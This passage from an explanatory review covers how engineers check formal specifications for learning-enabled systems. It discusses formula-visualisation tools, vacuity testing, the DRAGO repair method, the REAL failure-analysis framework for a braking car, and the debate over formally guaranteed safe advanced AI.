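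Several tools help people check whether a formula says what they meant. FRET simulates traces, and ltl2timeline, which Newcomb and Ochoa recommend, draws a formula as a timeline. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using STL Debugger to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it means and revises it if they differ from what was intended. The paper's authors found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

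Choosing the examples is the hard part. Siu's participants often accepted bad specifications, so it is better to look for runs that the formula allows but people would reject than for runs that look right. A program can help by comparing two plausible formulas and producing a trace that one allows and the other forbids. For the "upon" and "whenever" versions of the dressing robot's stopping rule, it could produce a trace in which the robot stops for only one step, and a dressing expert would only have to decide whether that is acceptable.

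A program can also compare the different formulas that a model writes for one requirement. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. A program can tell these harmless differences from real disagreements if both formulas use the same basic propositions. The models often chose different propositions, so engineers should define them first.

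Without shared propositions, people need another way to compare meanings. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses six language models as judges and validates each against an expert audit. This makes large tests easier to run, but the reliability of the judges' verdicts depends on the quality of that audit.

### Testing for empty satisfaction

To find out whether a system satisfies a formula for an empty reason, engineers can replace part of the formula with something stricter and check the system again. If the stricter version also holds, the replaced part made no difference. For the loading bay:

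| Stricter formula | If this also holds |
|---|---|
| G (in bay → false) | the robot never entered the bay |
| G (gate open) | the gate never closed, so the robot never had to stay out |

In either case, the tests provide no evidence that the robot respects the gate. The engineers should add runs in which the robot has a delivery for the bay and the gate is closed at first, then opens.

The same idea works for numbers. If the engineers had changed the dressing robot's collision-detection figure from 0.9 to 0.99 and seen no difference, they would have known that the number had no effect.

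A result like this doesn't always mean that something is wrong. A rule about what to do in a fire should rarely apply, and a robot shouldn't start fires just to avoid satisfying the rule emptily. But someone still has to test the rule, for instance in a simulation.

The test can also mislead if a learned component determines whether the "if" part is true, because when a detector misses the crouching worker, the robot appears never to have met anyone.

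### Expert review and automatic repair

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking every generated specification for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, links to the system's requirements and agreement with observed behaviour. These checks catch many careless errors, but GPT 5-mini's override formula would pass at least the syntax and satisfiability checks. Checking agreement with observed behaviour can be misleading if the system is unsafe, because a formula that permits the unsafe behaviour would pass this check.

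Expert review is therefore still necessary. To improve it, Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. They also suggest showing example runs beside each specification and learning from the training of auditors, who practise finding broken rules. They haven't tested these suggestions.

Asking a language model to review a specification can make it worse. Vaccarino and colleagues had models review and rewrite their own specifications on five benchmarks. The rewriting broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, and it broke more specifications than it fixed.

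Their alternative, DRAGO, lets a language model write the repair but not decide what is wrong. Fixed programs look for specific problems, such as a description that mentions four objects when the specification declares three, or a goal that no sequence of actions could reach. Each serious problem adds to an error score w, and DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it passes several further checks and

w(new version) < w(old version)

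Since the score must fall each time, the process can't loop. DRAGO broke only 1.3% of the correct specifications and raised the share of correct answers by 12.9 percentage points over a single attempt by the model. But it detects only errors that trigger one of its fixed rules, so it can miss a constraint that is too weak or a hazard that nobody mentioned. An answer can also be right when the specification is wrong, so the specifications may have improved less than the answers did.

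### Learning from failures

Some faults appear only when the system runs. Bennaceur and colleagues built their framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), around this idea. Its users repeatedly find failures, work out what caused them and change something. Bennaceur and colleagues tested it on their simulated braking car, which often failed to stop for children.

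REAL first separates valid failures from spurious ones. A failure is valid if it happens in conditions that the car should be able to handle, and spurious if the conditions are outside the car's intended domain. REAL counted failures in 50% fog as valid because such fog is plausible.

The second step groups similar failures and looks for an obstacle, which is a condition O that prevents the requirement:

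D(θ), S ⊨ O and O → ¬R

Here D(θ) is a particular scene, S is the system's specification and R is the requirement. For the braking car, one obstacle was that a child looks too small in the image for a confident detection. Another was bad weather, which makes the assumption "the pedestrian is visible" false. These obstacles need different responses because the first concerns the detector and the second concerns an assumption about the world.

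Bennaceur and colleagues then tried several changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| a larger detector | 17% higher accuracy, but late braking at short distances |
| further training on 1,000 labelled children | collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| further training on 50 labelled failures | almost no improvement |
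| gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| more precise requirements and assumptions | explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence |

They blame the larger detector's late braking on its extra processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

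The experiment shows that engineers can use failures to find a vague assumption and a possible repair. It doesn't show that REAL is better than other methods, because it didn't compare them, and the results come from small numbers of simulated runs. No real stakeholders took part. Their absence matters most for the last row of the table, because a team can make any failure disappear by weakening the requirement or declaring the scene out of scope. People who might be hit by the car should have a say in whether that is acceptable.

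REAL is also better at finding false assumptions than missing requirements. Its search program rewards runs in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily, so it looks for violations of requirements already written. If the car stops correctly but a cyclist behind runs into it, the search does not reward the run unless someone has included cyclists in the requirements. To find such hazards, engineers need other evidence, such as accident reports and user complaints.

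Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that the cycle of repairs will end, since each repair can cause new failures. Engineers can repeat the cycle in a simulator for a braking car, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Could this work for advanced AI?

Some researchers want to use formal specifications for AI systems far more capable than a pedestrian detector. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Wing, propose three components:

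- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

This closely resembles Zave and Jackson's relation D, S ⊨ R, with the world model in place of the domain assumptions. But the domain assumptions for a lift cover only a motor and a few sensors, whereas a world model for a very capable AI might have to cover markets, laboratories and human behaviour.

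Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification can't work for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world it relies on is accurate. Dickson thinks the harms people fear from advanced AI are too complex, and involve too many facts that nobody can measure, for such a model to be good enough.

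Supporters can reply that a model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting everything. For example, a car can be designed on the assumption that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The guarantee can also be a probability instead of a certainty, and the specification doesn't have to define all harm if the AI does only a narrow task.

This reply is good where people know which quantities to limit, but weaker against a cause that nobody has thought of. For example, a wider range for the wind would not have protected TaxiNet from the aircraft's own shadow, because the shadow wasn't in the model. Published guarantees already leave many assumptions about perception unstated, even though they cover much simpler systems.

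AI will probably make world models and specifications easier to write, but the results on translation suggest that someone would still have to check whether they match what people want. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* accordingly uses language models to propose specifications, not to validate them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. Its original plan was to build tools for writing models and specifications, train AI to produce solutions with proofs, and try these out in areas such as power grids.

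A power grid shows where the two sides might agree. Its frequency is easy to measure, engineers have good models of its physics, and "keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz" is a clear requirement. If an AI can only adjust the output of power stations, most of its effects pass through equipment that engineers can model. If it can also write to the people who run the grid, the world model has to include how they might respond, and Dickson's objection becomes much harder to answer.
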